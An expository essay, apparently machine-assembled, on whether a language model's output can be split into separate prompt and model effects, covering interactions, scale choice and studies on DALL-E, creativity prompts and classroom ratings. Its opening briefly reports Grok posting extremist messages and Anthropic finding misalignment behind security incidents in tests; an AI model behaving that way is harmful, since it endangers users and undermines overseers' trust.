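# Separating Prompt Effects from Model Effects in Language Models: The Attempts and Why They Fail

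## What it would mean to separate the prompt's effect from the model's

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The answer therefore depends on both the network and the text it started from. Here, the *model* is a trained network with fixed weights (the numbers set during training), served with its default settings. The *prompt* is all the text the model receives before it answers, including the user's question and any system prompt (standing instructions that an operator places before the conversation), persona or memory file.

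To find out how much the prompt and the model each contribute, researchers run several models on several prompts and measure a property of the output, called the *readout*, such as accuracy, a rating or the probability of a given word. The results form a table with models as rows and prompts as columns. Each *cell* is one model combined with one prompt, and its value is an average over repeated answers because models usually pick their tokens partly at random. The question is whether one set of numbers for the models and another for the prompts can reproduce the table.

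People make such attributions all the time, often after something has gone wrong. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic and other extremist messages. xAI blamed a code update "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok" (quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre), and in a longer extract reproduced by Willison (2025) it attributed the behavior to three lines of instructions. Musk said instead that the model was "too eager to please and easy to manipulate", according to Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its explanation of a set of security incidents in 2026. They occurred in tests whose prompts wrongly stated that there was no internet access. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, but later found misalignment in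 the models.

xAI reported that it had found the guilty lines by ablation, that is, by taking pieces out and watching whether the behaviour went away. Such a test compares cells within one row. It can show that a line mattered to Grok. Whether the same line would have set off another model is a question about other rows, and "independent of the model", if it means more than that nobody had touched the weights, is a claim about those rows too.

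### Sums and products

The simplest table that would support such a claim obeys

y(m,p) = c + a(m) + b(p)

where y(m,p) is the readout of model m under prompt p, c is a constant, a(m) depends only on the model and b(p) only on the prompt. By convention the a's average zero and so do the b's. Then c is the overall mean, and a(m) and b(p) are the *main effects*: how far a model sits from that mean over all the prompts, or a prompt over all the models. A table that fits the equation in every cell has an *additive split*. Replacing prompt p by prompt q changes the readout by b(q) − b(p), and m has dropped out, so the change is the same on every model. This is what would entitle someone to speak of "the prompt's effect" without naming a model. It would also save a great deal of work. Ten models and twenty prompts make 200 cells, but one full row and one full column, 29 cells in all, would determine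 the rest. Real prompts do not in general keep their effect from model to model, a point that Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points*, treats as already established.

Effects can also multiply:

y(m,p) = u(m) × v(p)

Suppose one model writes 100-word answers and another writes 300-word answers, and a request for brevity cuts them to 50 and 150 words. No additive split fits, because the request removes 50 words from one answer and 150 from the other, but a single factor of one half describes both cuts. If the readout y is always positive, logarithms turn the product of a model factor u(m) and a prompt factor v(p) into a sum, log y = log u(m) + log v(p). Additive and multiplicative tables are both *separable*, meaning that a fixed rule combines one term for the model with one for the prompt.

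### What the split leaves over

With two models and two prompts, the departure from an additive split is a difference of differences:

[y(B,q) − y(B,p)] − [y(A,q) − y(A,p)]

If switching from p to q adds 20 points on model A and 8 on model B, the result is −12; under an additive split it would be zero. In a larger table each cell has its own *interaction*, which is the cell's value minus the additive prediction:

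interaction(m,p) = y(m,p) − mean of row m − mean of column p + overall mean

*Reliability*, a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, uses the same formula for test-takers and test questions. The table below shows invented accuracies, in per cent.

| | Plain question | With worked examples | With expert persona | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 41 | 61 | 48 | 50 |
| Model B | 56 | 64 | 60 | 60 |
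| Model C | 68 | 70 | 72 | 70 |
| Mean | 55 | 65 | 60 | 60 |

Model A averages 10 points below the overall mean of 60, and worked examples average 5 above it, so the additive prediction for model A with worked examples is 60 − 10 + 5 = 55. The actual score is 61, an interaction of +6. For model C with worked examples, the prediction is 75 and the interaction is −5. Worked examples beat the plain question by an average of 10 points across the three models, but the individual gains are 20, 8 and 2. A main effect is an average over a particular set of models and prompts, so removing model C raises the average gain to 14.

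Squaring the three kinds of deviation and averaging them over the nine cells gives 66.7 for models, 16.7 for prompts and 10.7 for interaction. These add up to 94, the table's total variance, because main effects and interactions are uncorrelated when every model is run with every prompt. As shares of the total, these *variance components* are 71, 18 and 11 per cent. Estimates for a wider population of models and prompts also correct for the small number of rows and columns. Real data add a component for repeated sampling. As the Stanford AIMS Lab chapter explains, a researcher with only one graded answer per cell cannot separate this component from the interaction. A low score could come from the model's particular weakness under that prompt or from an unlucky draw, and the researcher would have to run the cell again to tell which.

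In educational testing, where a "prompt" is an essay question, Brennan's *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* describes the interaction component roughly as the extent to which people's rank order changes from one question to another. The description is approximate because unequal gains produce interaction even when the order stays the same. A small component doesn't guarantee a stable order either. Interaction accounts for only 11 per cent of the variation in the invented table, yet choosing a prompt for model C by the column means would give the wrong one. Worked examples have the highest average score, but on model C they score 70 and the persona scores 72.

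### The choice of scale

The arithmetic so far used percentage points. Statisticians often prefer the *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p, which has no upper or lower limit. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter writes its additive split on that scale. A probability of 0.50 has log-odds of 0, and 0.90 has log-odds of about 2.2. If a prompt adds 1 to the log-odds of two models that start at these values, the first goes from 0.50 to 0.73 and the second from 0.90 to 0.96. There is no interaction in log-odds, but in percentage points the prompt looks almost four times as strong on the weaker model. Conversely, a five-point gain from 0.50 to 0.55 adds 0.20 to the log-odds, while one from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.75. For rare behaviours the log-odds scale comes close to the product form, so adding 1 multiplies a probability of one in a thousand by about 2.7.

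Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, illustrates the difficulty with a two-by-two table of success rates. The first row holds 0.6 and 0.3, and the second row starts with 0.8. For there to be no interaction, the fourth cell must be 0.5 if effects add, 0.4 if they multiply (since 0.3 is half of 0.6), and 0.53 if they add on the log-odds scale. An observed 0.45 would then be a positive interaction if effects multiply and a negative one in the other two cases. The choice matters in practice for right-or-wrong outcomes, because Domingue et al. (2022) found that linear models fitted to yes/no and count outcomes yield "catastrophic levels of bias and false discovery" about interactions.

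Psychologists have argued over this since Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*. Loftus considered memory experiments, where the probability of a correct answer stands in for something unobserved, such as the quality of the stored information. He took one pattern of forgetting and applied four possible curves linking quality to probability. The interaction remained under two curves, disappeared under one and reversed under the other. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) argue in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* that a single proper scale may not exist, because any process that explains the data may itself rest on a deeper one with a different scale. They don't object to reading the interaction as a fact about the measured quantity. That seems right for prompts too. An operator who pays for each wrong answer cares about percentage points, regardless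 of the log-odds, but someone who says that a prompt acts equally strongly on two models has to name a scale and justify it.

### Reversals

Some interactions survive every such choice. Suppose that f is any change of scale that preserves order (a larger readout stays larger) and that it makes the table additive, f(y(m,p)) = c + a(m) + b(p). Then:

f(y(m,q)) − f(y(m,p)) = b(q) − b(p) for every model m;

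since f preserves order, y(m,q) − y(m,p) has the same sign as b(q) − b(p), for every model m.

So if switching from p to q raises the readout on one model, it must raise it on all of them. A *sign reversal*, where the switch raises the readout on some models and lowers it on others, rules out every f. By the same argument, a model that beats another under one prompt must beat it under every prompt. A *rank reversal* occurs when a new prompt changes which model leads or a new model changes which prompt leads. If model A goes from 40 to 70 while model B goes from 50 to 60, both gain and the lead changes. If A goes from 40 to 50 while B goes from 80 to 70, B stays ahead, but the switch raises A's readout and lowers B's. No change of scale can make either example additive. The product form has the same limits when the readout is positive, because its logarithm is additive. If the readout can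 be negative, a negative model factor could reproduce a sign reversal, but then the direction of the prompt's effect depends on the model.

Wagenmakers and colleagues call these interactions nonremovable and the others removable. An interaction is removable if some scale eliminates it, even if there is no other reason to use that scale. In the invented table, the columns for the plain question and the worked examples contain no reversal. Relabeling their six scores from 41, 56, 61, 64, 68 and 70 to 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 makes every model gain exactly 2. Converting the scores to log-odds does not equalize the gains, which become 0.81, 0.33 and 0.09. When the persona column is included, no scale removes the interaction. Of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions that Wagenmakers and colleagues collected from one year of a psychology journal, they classed only four as nonremovable.

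*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) gives a quick check for two-by-two tables. The difference of differences is halved to make it comparable with the main effects. If the result is larger than the smaller main effect, no change of scale removes the interaction. In the paper's table with rows 16, 4 and 4, 1, the result is not larger, and taking logarithms to base 2 gives 4, 2 and 2, 0, which is additive. The paper also corrects Loftus, who took main effects to be safe under any order-preserving change. If the same numbers are rearranged into rows 16, 1 and 4, 4, the first row has the higher mean, 8.5 against 4. After logarithms the rows are 4, 0 and 2, 2, and their means are equal. If the rows were models, whether one was better on average would depend on the scale. Averages can also hide every difference in a table. In an example from *How Interaction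 Denies Objectivity*, boys gain 40 with schoolbook X and 20 with schoolbook Y, girls do the reverse, and every row and column mean is 30.

In larger tables the absence of reversals is not enough. Loftus gives an example with three rows and three columns, here recast as models and prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model R | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Model S | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
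| Model T | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The prompts fall in the same order for every model, and the models fall in the same order for every prompt. But if some scale made the table additive, 0.70 > 0.65 would mean a(R) + b(2) > a(S) + b(3), and 0.45 > 0.35 would mean a(S) + b(1) > a(T) + b(2). Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the shared terms gives a(R) + b(1) > a(T) + b(3). The table has 0.50 and 0.55 in those cells, which contradicts this inequality, so no such scale exists. The table violates a condition that measurement theorists call double cancellation.

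These proofs assume exact cell values, but measured values have sampling error. *The monotonic linear model* (2026) discusses how to test whether an interaction is removable. Wagenmakers and colleagues set aside a borderline class in which a change has no effect in one row and some effect in another. Strictly, no order-preserving scale removes that pattern, because it cannot turn a zero difference into a positive one. But samples rarely establish an exact zero, especially near a ceiling, where a model that already scores 99 per cent has almost no room to improve. Small reversals are also uncertain. If model C's scores of 70 and 72 each came from a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference would be about four and a half points, and the reversal could easily be chance.

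## Image generators: dividing an improvement between a new model and new prompts

When a better model replaces an old one, users start to write different prompts, so two things change at once. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the improvement comes from each. They used DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, two OpenAI models that turn written descriptions into pictures. The main experiment ran in December 2023. OpenAI withdrew both models from its API, the interface for developers, on 12 May 2026, according to Notebookcheck. The case is still a good one to start with because it has only two models and two sets of prompts, and the researchers tested all four combinations.

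They recruited 2,059 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and kept 1,893 after excluding those who submitted too few prompts, kept repeating the same one or skipped the final survey. They randomly assigned each person one of 15 target images and one of three systems: DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of the prompt. Participants had 25 minutes to reproduce the target by writing at least ten prompts. They earned $4, plus $8 if their best image ranked in the top fifth. The systems kept no memory of earlier attempts, so each prompt had to work without relying on previous ones.

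The researchers measured how close each picture was to the target using CLIP, a neural network that converts an image into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that similar images get similar lists. The score was the cosine similarity of the two lists, which depends on the angle between them and reaches 1 when they point in the same direction. Because one prompt yields a different picture each time, the researchers generated ten pictures per prompt and averaged their scores. People with DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people with DALL-E 2, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer.

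### The replay

The researchers divided the 0.0164 improvement by submitting the DALL-E 2 group's prompts (the old prompts) and the DALL-E 3 group's prompts (the new prompts) to both models. Each column of the table represents several thousand prompts by more than 600 people. Because participants were assigned to groups at random, a difference between the columns should reflect what people learned from the model they used. The researchers ran this replay in March and June 2024, and also regenerated the original pairings in case the models had changed in the meantime. In an earlier version of the paper, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) note that their preregistration (the plan they filed before collecting data) mentioned the replay only as something they might explore.

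In the notation of the previous section, their two definitions are

model effect = y(DALL-E 3, old prompts) − y(DALL-E 2, old prompts)

prompting effect = y(DALL-E 3, new prompts) − y(DALL-E 3, old prompts)

The model effect was 0.0084, or 51 per cent of the gain, and the prompting effect was 0.0079, or 48 per cent (p = 0.024, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty). The two don't quite add up to the total gain of 0.0164 because each figure comes from a separate regression.

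The two effects must add up to the whole gain whatever the four cells contain, because the cell for old prompts on DALL-E 3 is added in the first definition and subtracted in the second, so it cancels. The near-perfect sum is therefore not evidence that the effects are separable, since it would appear even if the interaction between model and prompts were very large.

### The other order

The definitions change the model first and the prompts second. The reverse replay, with new prompts on DALL-E 2, supplies what is needed to go the other way. Here are the four cells, expressed as gains over old prompts on DALL-E 2:

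| | Old prompts | New prompts | Gain from new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0164 | 0.0080 |
| Gain from DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 | 0.0144 | |

On DALL-E 2, the new prompts gained only 0.0020, which Jahani and colleagues could not distinguish from zero (p = 0.56). So if the prompts change first, they account for 12 per cent of the improvement, and the model accounts for the other 0.0144, or 88 per cent. The paper does not give this second split, which follows from the published figures by subtraction, as do the interaction and the averages below.

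DALL-E 3 alone adds 0.0084 and the new prompts alone add 0.0020, a sum of 0.0104, but together they add 0.0164. The extra 0.0060 is the difference of differences (0.0080 − 0.0020) and makes up more than a third of the total gain. It appears only when both changes are in place, and a step-by-step split credits all of it to whichever change comes second.

The paper reports no test of whether the 0.0060 is due to chance. The contrast between p = 0.024 and p = 0.56 does not provide one, because the 0.0020 is very uncertain (its p-value implies a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.005 to 0.009). Comparing the model's gain on the new prompts, 0.0144, with its gain on the old ones, 0.0084, is more precise, since each gain compares identical texts on two models. The p-value for the 0.0084 is below one in a hundred million, which implies a standard error of at most 0.0015. If the 0.0144 is about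 as precise, the difference between the two gains has a standard error of about 0.002 and is nearly three standard errors from zero. The interaction is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

The paper counts the model change first and the prompt change second because, in practice, people adapt their prompts after the model changes. For this task, a firm that upgrades but keeps its old prompts forgoes about half of the possible gain. A firm that keeps the old model and borrows the new prompts gains almost nothing, as the other row of the table shows. Both figures are correct, but the 48 per cent applies to prompting on DALL-E 3, and it is misleading to quote it as the contribution of prompting in general. Jahani and colleagues concede in an endnote that the two mechanisms "may interact". The word "complement" in the paper's title also suggests this, since in economics a complement raises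 the value of something else.

### What averaging does

One way to avoid choosing an order is to average the results of both. The model's share becomes (0.0084 + 0.0144)/2 = 0.0114, about 70 per cent of the gain, and the prompts' share becomes (0.0080 + 0.0020)/2 = 0.0050, about 30 per cent. This average is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a joint payoff among cooperating players.

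It removes the arbitrary choice of order, and its shares still add up to the whole. They are also easy to interpret, because in a two-by-two table they are the main effects. DALL-E 3's advantage is 0.0114 when averaged across the two sets of prompts, and the new prompts' advantage is 0.0050 when averaged across the two models. But each share consists of what a change achieves alone plus half of the 0.0060. Neither change produces any of the 0.0060 by itself, so a rule that treats the two alike has to split it equally. That equal split is a convention, and the scores in the table are also consistent with an 80/20 split.

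The averages also don't predict what anyone will gain by changing only the model or only the prompts. Starting from DALL-E 2 with the old prompts, upgrading the model gains 0.0084, compared with an average of 0.0114, and switching to the new prompts gains 0.0020, compared with an average of 0.0050. What these shares could mean for credit is a separate question.

Another option is to change the scale, which can remove the interaction but doesn't determine the split, beyond showing that the model contributed more than the prompts. In the measured cells, DALL-E 3 beats the older model with both sets of prompts, and the new prompts beat the old ones on both models. There is therefore no reversal, and the interaction is removable in the sense of the previous section. Relabelling the four cells 0, 1, 2 and 3 makes the table additive, with 2 for the model and 1 for the prompts, so the prompts' share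 is a third. Relabelling them 0, 1, 9 and 10 also makes it additive, but the prompts' share is then a tenth. Other relabellings can give the prompts any share below one half.

Even that result depends on how similarity is scored. With DreamSim, a similarity measure that tracks human judgement more closely, Jahani and colleagues attribute 54 per cent of the improvement to the model and 45 per cent to the prompts in their own order of steps. When they standardize the CLIP scores within each target image and attempt, the shares are 43 per cent for the model and 56 per cent for the prompts.

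### Why the new prompts needed the new model

The paper's explanation is that richer prompts help only if the model can act on the extra information. The longer prompts fit this explanation, because nouns and adjectives made up nearly the same proportion of the words in both groups (48 and 49 per cent), so the additional words were probably description and not padding. One participant, trying to reproduce an abstract painting, specified a square tilted at 12 degrees, which helps only if the generator can follow such an instruction.

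The replay doesn't establish the explanation, however. People adjusted their prompts to one particular model, and they may have learned to suit its quirks as well as to use its greater capacity. Either would produce a gain on DALL-E 3 and almost none on DALL-E 2. Testing the prompts on a third model, at least as capable as DALL-E 3 but trained differently, could have separated the two, because added detail should still help but wording suited to DALL-E 3's quirks should not. The paper says that it cannot isolate the effects of particular changes such as length or wording.

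Their mathematical framework helps less than one might hope. It sets output quality at

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and x the effort that goes into the prompt. Here −ln(1 − Q) equals θsx, a plain product, so in the theory model and prompt are separable once the scale is right. The data don't oblige. Treat similarity as Q and suppose that old prompts on DALL-E 2 scored 0.80, which is within the range of average scores for the 15 targets. The new prompts then multiply −ln(1 − Q) by 1.006 on DALL-E 2 and by 1.026 on DALL-E 3. Under the formula the two factors would be equal.

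The formula also gives the prompting effect the wrong sign. If each unit of effort reduces the user's payoff by k, the best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), which falls as the model improves whenever θs is more than about 2.7 times k. Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero, so people with the better model should put less effort into their prompts and give up a little quality, which would make the prompting effect negative. The experiment found longer prompts and a positive effect. Jahani and colleagues call the formula illustrative, and it is probably best to treat it only as an illustration and rely on the four cells.

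### A second task and a hidden rewriter

In the summer of 2025 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,857 participants, who had no target to match and instead designed a logo for an invented organization, such as a family brewery in Vermont. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, judged nearly 21 million pairs of logos, and a standard statistical method converted the wins and losses into a strength score for each logo. The average score was 0.8075 higher with DALL-E 3. Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 accounted for 0.748 of this gain (92.7 per cent), which left 0.0577 (7.2 per cent, p = 0.101) for the new prompts. In the reverse replay, the new prompts lowered the average score on DALL-E 2 by 0.0125 (p = 0.62).

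The order of the steps hardly matters here. If the prompts are changed first, they account for about −2 per cent of the improvement and the model for 102 per cent. Averaged over both orders, the prompts account for about 3 per cent. The estimated effect of the new prompts is positive on DALL-E 3 (0.0577) and negative on DALL-E 2 (−0.0125), but neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

Participants with DALL-E 3 again wrote prompts about 25 per cent longer, so they had adapted, but by this measure adapting helped them very little. Prompts accounted for 7 per cent of the improvement, compared with 48 per cent in the experiment with a fixed target, although both experiments compared the same two models. Jahani and colleagues attribute the difference to the task, arguing that precise wording matters when there is a fixed target and much less when many different results would do. That is plausible,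 but the experiments also measured improvement differently. Similarity to a target has a ceiling, unlike the strength score. The strength score may also be poor at detecting what a better prompt adds, because the people who judged about 19,000 pairs of logos often disagreed.

The remaining participants used DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's default setup, in which GPT-4, a language model, rewrote each prompt, usually adding detail, before the image generator received it. Participants could not see this happen. In the image-matching task, this group's advantage over the DALL-E 2 group was only 0.0069, so the rewriting erased 58 per cent of the gain (95 per cent interval 40 to 76). The researchers found that GPT-4 often added things unrelated to the target. In the logo task, which had no target, rewriting made no significant difference.

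GPT-4's rewriting also affects the main comparison. OpenAI provided no way to turn it off, so for the ordinary DALL-E 3 group the researchers began each prompt with a hidden instruction telling GPT-4 not to change the text. Jahani and colleagues report that GPT-4 still altered 59 per cent of the prompts, though more lightly. An old prompt replayed word for word on the new model could therefore reach the image generator with different wording, and GPT-4 may account for some of the 0.0084. The replay did not hold the prompt fixed if GPT-4 counts as part of the prompt. If GPT-4 counts as part of the model instead, the model as served by default includes the full rewriting, and the upgrade was worth 0.0069 rather than 0.0164.

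## Idea generation and classroom ratings: dividing the variance of the output

With two models and two sets of prompts, one difference of differences describes the whole interaction. A table of 120 cells contains thousands of them, so researchers usually report variance components instead. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) does this for 12 models and 10 prompts.

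The study used the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, here a plastic bottle. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2, xAI's Grok 4.1 and several smaller open models, all on default settings in December 2025. Of the ten prompts, one was a plain baseline. Five used well-known strategies: an example answer, hints to think across fields such as art and survival, a warning against generic ideas, a request to think step by step, and a persona ("You are the most creative person on the planet"). The other four changed the baseline only slightly, with synonyms, a formatting rule, a new word order or typing errors. Each model answered each prompt 100 times.

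Haase and colleagues measured the originality and fluency of every answer. Originality is the average score, from 1 to 5, that an automated scorer gave the answer's ideas, and fluency is the number of ideas.

### From 12,000 answers to four percentages

Their statistical model adds two terms to the additive split:

y(m,p,r) = c + a(m) + b(p) + i(m,p) + e(m,p,r)

Here r numbers the 100 runs, i(m,p) is the interaction and e(m,p,r) is how far one run falls from the average of its cell. Grok with the persona prompt shows how the pieces fit. The overall mean for originality is 3.62. Grok averages 3.72 over all prompts and the persona averages 3.89 over all models, so the additive prediction is 3.72 + 3.89 − 3.62 = 3.99. Grok's 100 answers actually averaged 4.39, an interaction of +0.40. Individual answers scattered around 4.39 with a standard deviation of 0.15, and that scatter is the sampling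 term. The resulting variance components, in per cent of the total, are:

| Source | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.94 | 51.25 |
| Prompt | 36.43 | 4.22 |
| Interaction | 12.07 | 10.83 |
| Repeated sampling | 10.56 | 33.70 |

The interaction for fluency is the remainder after subtracting the three shares that the paper states, and the published cell averages confirm it.

Averaging over 100 runs removes almost all the sampling noise, so the first three rows describe the differences between cells. For originality, the additive part makes up 77.37 of 89.44, or about 86 per cent, which is a good fit by most standards. A prompt typically moves the originality score, averaged over the models, by about 0.16 points, and the additive prediction for a cell is typically off by about 0.09 points.

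The additive split's errors still matter for choosing a prompt. The two best prompts, the persona and the hints, average 3.89 and 3.88, so the split predicts nearly equal scores for them on every model. But the persona scores 0.28 higher than the hints on Grok and 0.25 higher on Claude, and 0.32 lower on Alibaba's Qwen 3 235B. Six models score higher with the persona, five with the hints, and GPT 5.2 scores about the same with both. Grok ranks first of the twelve models with the persona and eleventh with the step-by-step prompt.

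Some of this interaction would remain under any change of scale, because the step-by-step prompt lowers Grok's originality from 3.52 at baseline to 3.30 but raises Claude's from 3.50 to 3.57. With 100 runs per cell, both changes are many times larger than their standard errors, so the difference in sign is not due to chance.

Haase and colleagues suggest that the persona brings out creative ability only in models capable of role-play. The results across models support this weakly at best. Gemma 3 27B, one of the smallest models tested, gained 0.54 from the persona, while Qwen 3 235B gained 0.11 and Llama 3.3 70B gained 0.12.

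### A small share with a large effect

For fluency, the number of ideas produced, the interaction between prompt and model is about two and a half times the prompt's main effect. Variation between prompts within a single model combines the two, and the interaction accounts for 72 per cent of it, so most of a prompt's effect on fluency is specific to the model.

That holds when one counts ideas. GPT 5.1 and GPT 5.2 list more than 150 ideas per answer on average, and Mistral Nemo lists 11, so any cut in proportion to length looks enormous on the first two and tiny on the third. The two GPT models alone supply about three quarters of the interaction. Taking logarithms of the 120 published averages changes the picture:

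| Share of the variance between cells (per cent) | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 77 | 6 | 16 |
| Logarithm of the number | 82 | 11 | 7 |

On the logarithmic scale, the prompt's main effect is larger than the interaction, and about 60 per cent of a prompt's effect within a model is common to all the models. Some interaction remains on any scale, because the step-by-step prompt raises Claude's average from 45 ideas to 76 and lowers GPT 5.2's from 177 to 140.

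In Haase and colleagues' table, the persona prompt reduced the number of ideas on every one of the 12 models, from an average of 58 with the baseline to 20, even though prompts account for only 4.22 per cent of the variance in fluency. They misread that small share when they write that their prompts "have little impact on how many ideas a model generates". The share is small because the gap between the two GPT models and the rest makes up most of the total variance. Without those two models, the variance between models falls to about a twentieth of its former size, and the prompt's share of the variance between cells rises from 6 to 17 per cent, although the remaining models behave exactly as before.

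### What happens with one run per cell

Many prompt studies run each prompt once. Haase and colleagues warn that such studies mistake sampling noise for effects of prompts or models, and their figures can be used to estimate how much. If they had run each of the 120 cells only once, the noise would have had no term of its own. It would have spread over the terms for models, prompts and their interaction in proportion to their degrees of freedom (the number of independent comparisons each contains), which are 11, 9 and 99 respectively. For fluency, the expected shares of the variance would have been about 54 per cent for models, 7 for prompts and 39 for the interaction. All three shares would be too high, and the interaction's would be inflated by far the most.

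A study of a single model has no other sources to divide the variance among, so all the noise is counted in the apparent effect of the prompt. With one run per prompt, chance would account for about 69 per cent of the variance between prompts in fluency and 18 per cent in originality, averaged over these models.

The average conceals large differences between models. The sampling variance in fluency is largely a property of three models rather than of the sampling procedure. GPT 5.1 accounts for about 60 per cent of it, and the two Qwen models for most of the rest. Under the baseline prompt, the standard deviation of the number of ideas between runs was 132 for GPT 5.1 and less than 3 for Gemini 3 Pro.

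*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) shows how relying on single runs can cause errors in routing, where software sends each user's request to the model likely to answer it best. Good routing depends on the interaction between model and request, since a model's average quality is the same for every request. The model accounted for 7.4 per cent of the variance in the usefulness of the answers, the request for 44 per cent, the interaction for 24 per cent and repeated draws for 25 per cent. The last two are nearly equal, so a single answer is about half noise as a measure of how well a model suits a request. The model that gave the best single answer also had the best average over the remaining answers on only 69 per cent of requests.

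### Other prompts, other shares

Those figures also give prompts and models quite different weights from the ones in the bottle experiment, partly because users' requests differ from each other far more than ten ways of asking about a bottle do. Variance shares depend heavily on which prompts and models researchers choose to include.

Haase and colleagues' originality table demonstrates this without any new data. It contains five strategy prompts and four minor rewordings, and the analysis can use either group alongside the baseline. The shares of the variance between cells then come out as follows, in per cent:

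| Prompts included | Model | Prompt | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 46 | 41 | 13 |
| Baseline and five strategies | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Baseline and four rewordings | 83 | 11 | 6 |

Each row uses the same models and the same answers. A researcher who tested only rewordings would conclude that the model matters about seven times as much as the prompt, while one who tested only strategies would conclude that the two matter equally.

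The published confidence intervals do not account for this. Haase and colleagues computed the interval for the prompt's share of originality, a narrow 35.82 to 37.14 per cent, by repeatedly resampling the runs within each cell. It therefore shows how much the share would vary if someone ran the same 120 cells again, but not how much it would change with ten other prompts.

A single unusual prompt can make prompt wording account for most of the uncertainty in a score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) analysed several evaluations, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. One of the five MMLU prompt wordings did not tell the model to answer with a letter, and the software cut off many of its answers. Messing excluded that wording. Scoring the cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt-related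 share of the uncertainty in the final score to 70 per cent.

The terms for this problem come from generalizability theory, the branch of educational measurement that also produced most of these methods. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to others the researcher would have accepted equally well. The analyst treats prompts as *random* if they stand for a wider population of acceptable wordings, and the results are then estimates for that population. Models are *fixed* if the researcher cares only about the particular ones tested, in which case the results apply only to them. The tutorial recommends treating models as fixed when a study uses a specific set.

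In the bottle experiment, correcting for the small number of prompts and models changes no share of the variance by more than two percentage points, judging by the test statistics in the paper. But the correction assumes that the ten prompts resemble a random draw from the population of interest. Haase and colleagues chose theirs from the research literature to represent different strategies, which is sensible but gives a poor estimate of how much prompts vary in general.

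The theory also has a second step, the *decision study*, which uses the estimated components to predict how precise a different design would be. If a researcher wants a prompt's average effect over many similar models, the error due to interaction shrinks with the square root of the number of models tested, so testing four models instead of one halves it. Testing more models does not shrink the interaction itself, which still fully affects an operator who will use only one of them.

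### Classroom ratings

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, applied the same theory to a task on which models do badly. They gave 16 models transcripts of mathematics lessons from American primary schools and asked them to rate aspects of the teaching, such as how well the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. The main analysis used four of the seven rating tasks. Each model received three prompts for each task: a basic one, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning and one with extra detail from the scoring guide.

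Hardy and Kim compared the ratings with each teacher's value-added measure, an existing estimate of how much more the teacher's pupils learned in a year than their earlier results predicted. They put the ratings and measures on a common scale and defined the error as the squared difference between them. They then divided the variance of this error among four sources (model, prompt, task and transcript) and all their interactions.

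Hardy and Kim conclude that the choice of model and prompt reliably accounts for only 15 per cent of the error. This matches the sum of the main effects and two-way interactions that involve the model or the prompt: 7 per cent for the model, 2 for the prompt, 2 for the interaction between them, 3 for model and task, 1 for prompt and task, and 0 for the interaction of either with the transcript. The interaction between model and prompt has a 95 per cent interval from 0 to 4 per cent. In their appendix, Hardy and Kim infer that the shifts that prompts produce are "largely additive and limited in magnitude".

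When errors are averaged over lessons, an additive split seems to work for this table, mainly because there is so little variance to divide between model and prompt. It does not work for single lessons, because the three-way interaction of model, prompt and transcript accounts for 14 per cent of the variance, seven times as much as the interaction of model and prompt alone. Changing the prompt alters a model's error in a direction that depends on the lesson. These changes mostly cancel in the average, so the average hides them from someone who uses one model to assess one teacher.

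Some of the 14 per cent may come from squaring the errors. Suppose one model rates a lesson one point too low, another rates it one point too high, and a new prompt adds half a point to both ratings. The ratings show no interaction, but the first model's squared error falls from 1 to 0.25 and the second's rises from 1 to 2.25. Whenever models disagree about particular lessons, a prompt with the same effect on every rating will produce this kind of interaction in the squared errors.

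Hardy and Kim's explanation for the weak influence of model and prompt is that the models share their errors, probably because they learned from similar text. Their correlations support the first part, since the models' ratings agree with each other more than with those of expert human raters. The decomposition is less clear. Errors common to all models and prompts belong to the task, the transcript and the interaction of those two. The table shows how much these contribute, in per cent, for the main analysis and for two further ones that keep track of whether a rating was too high or too low:

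| Component | Squared error, four tasks | Signed error, four tasks | Signed error, seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task, transcript and their interaction | 14 | 18 | 45 |
| Model | 7 | 9 | 4 |
| Prompt | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model × prompt | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Model × task × transcript | 19 | 20 | 12 |
| Model × prompt × transcript | 14 | 13 | 4 |

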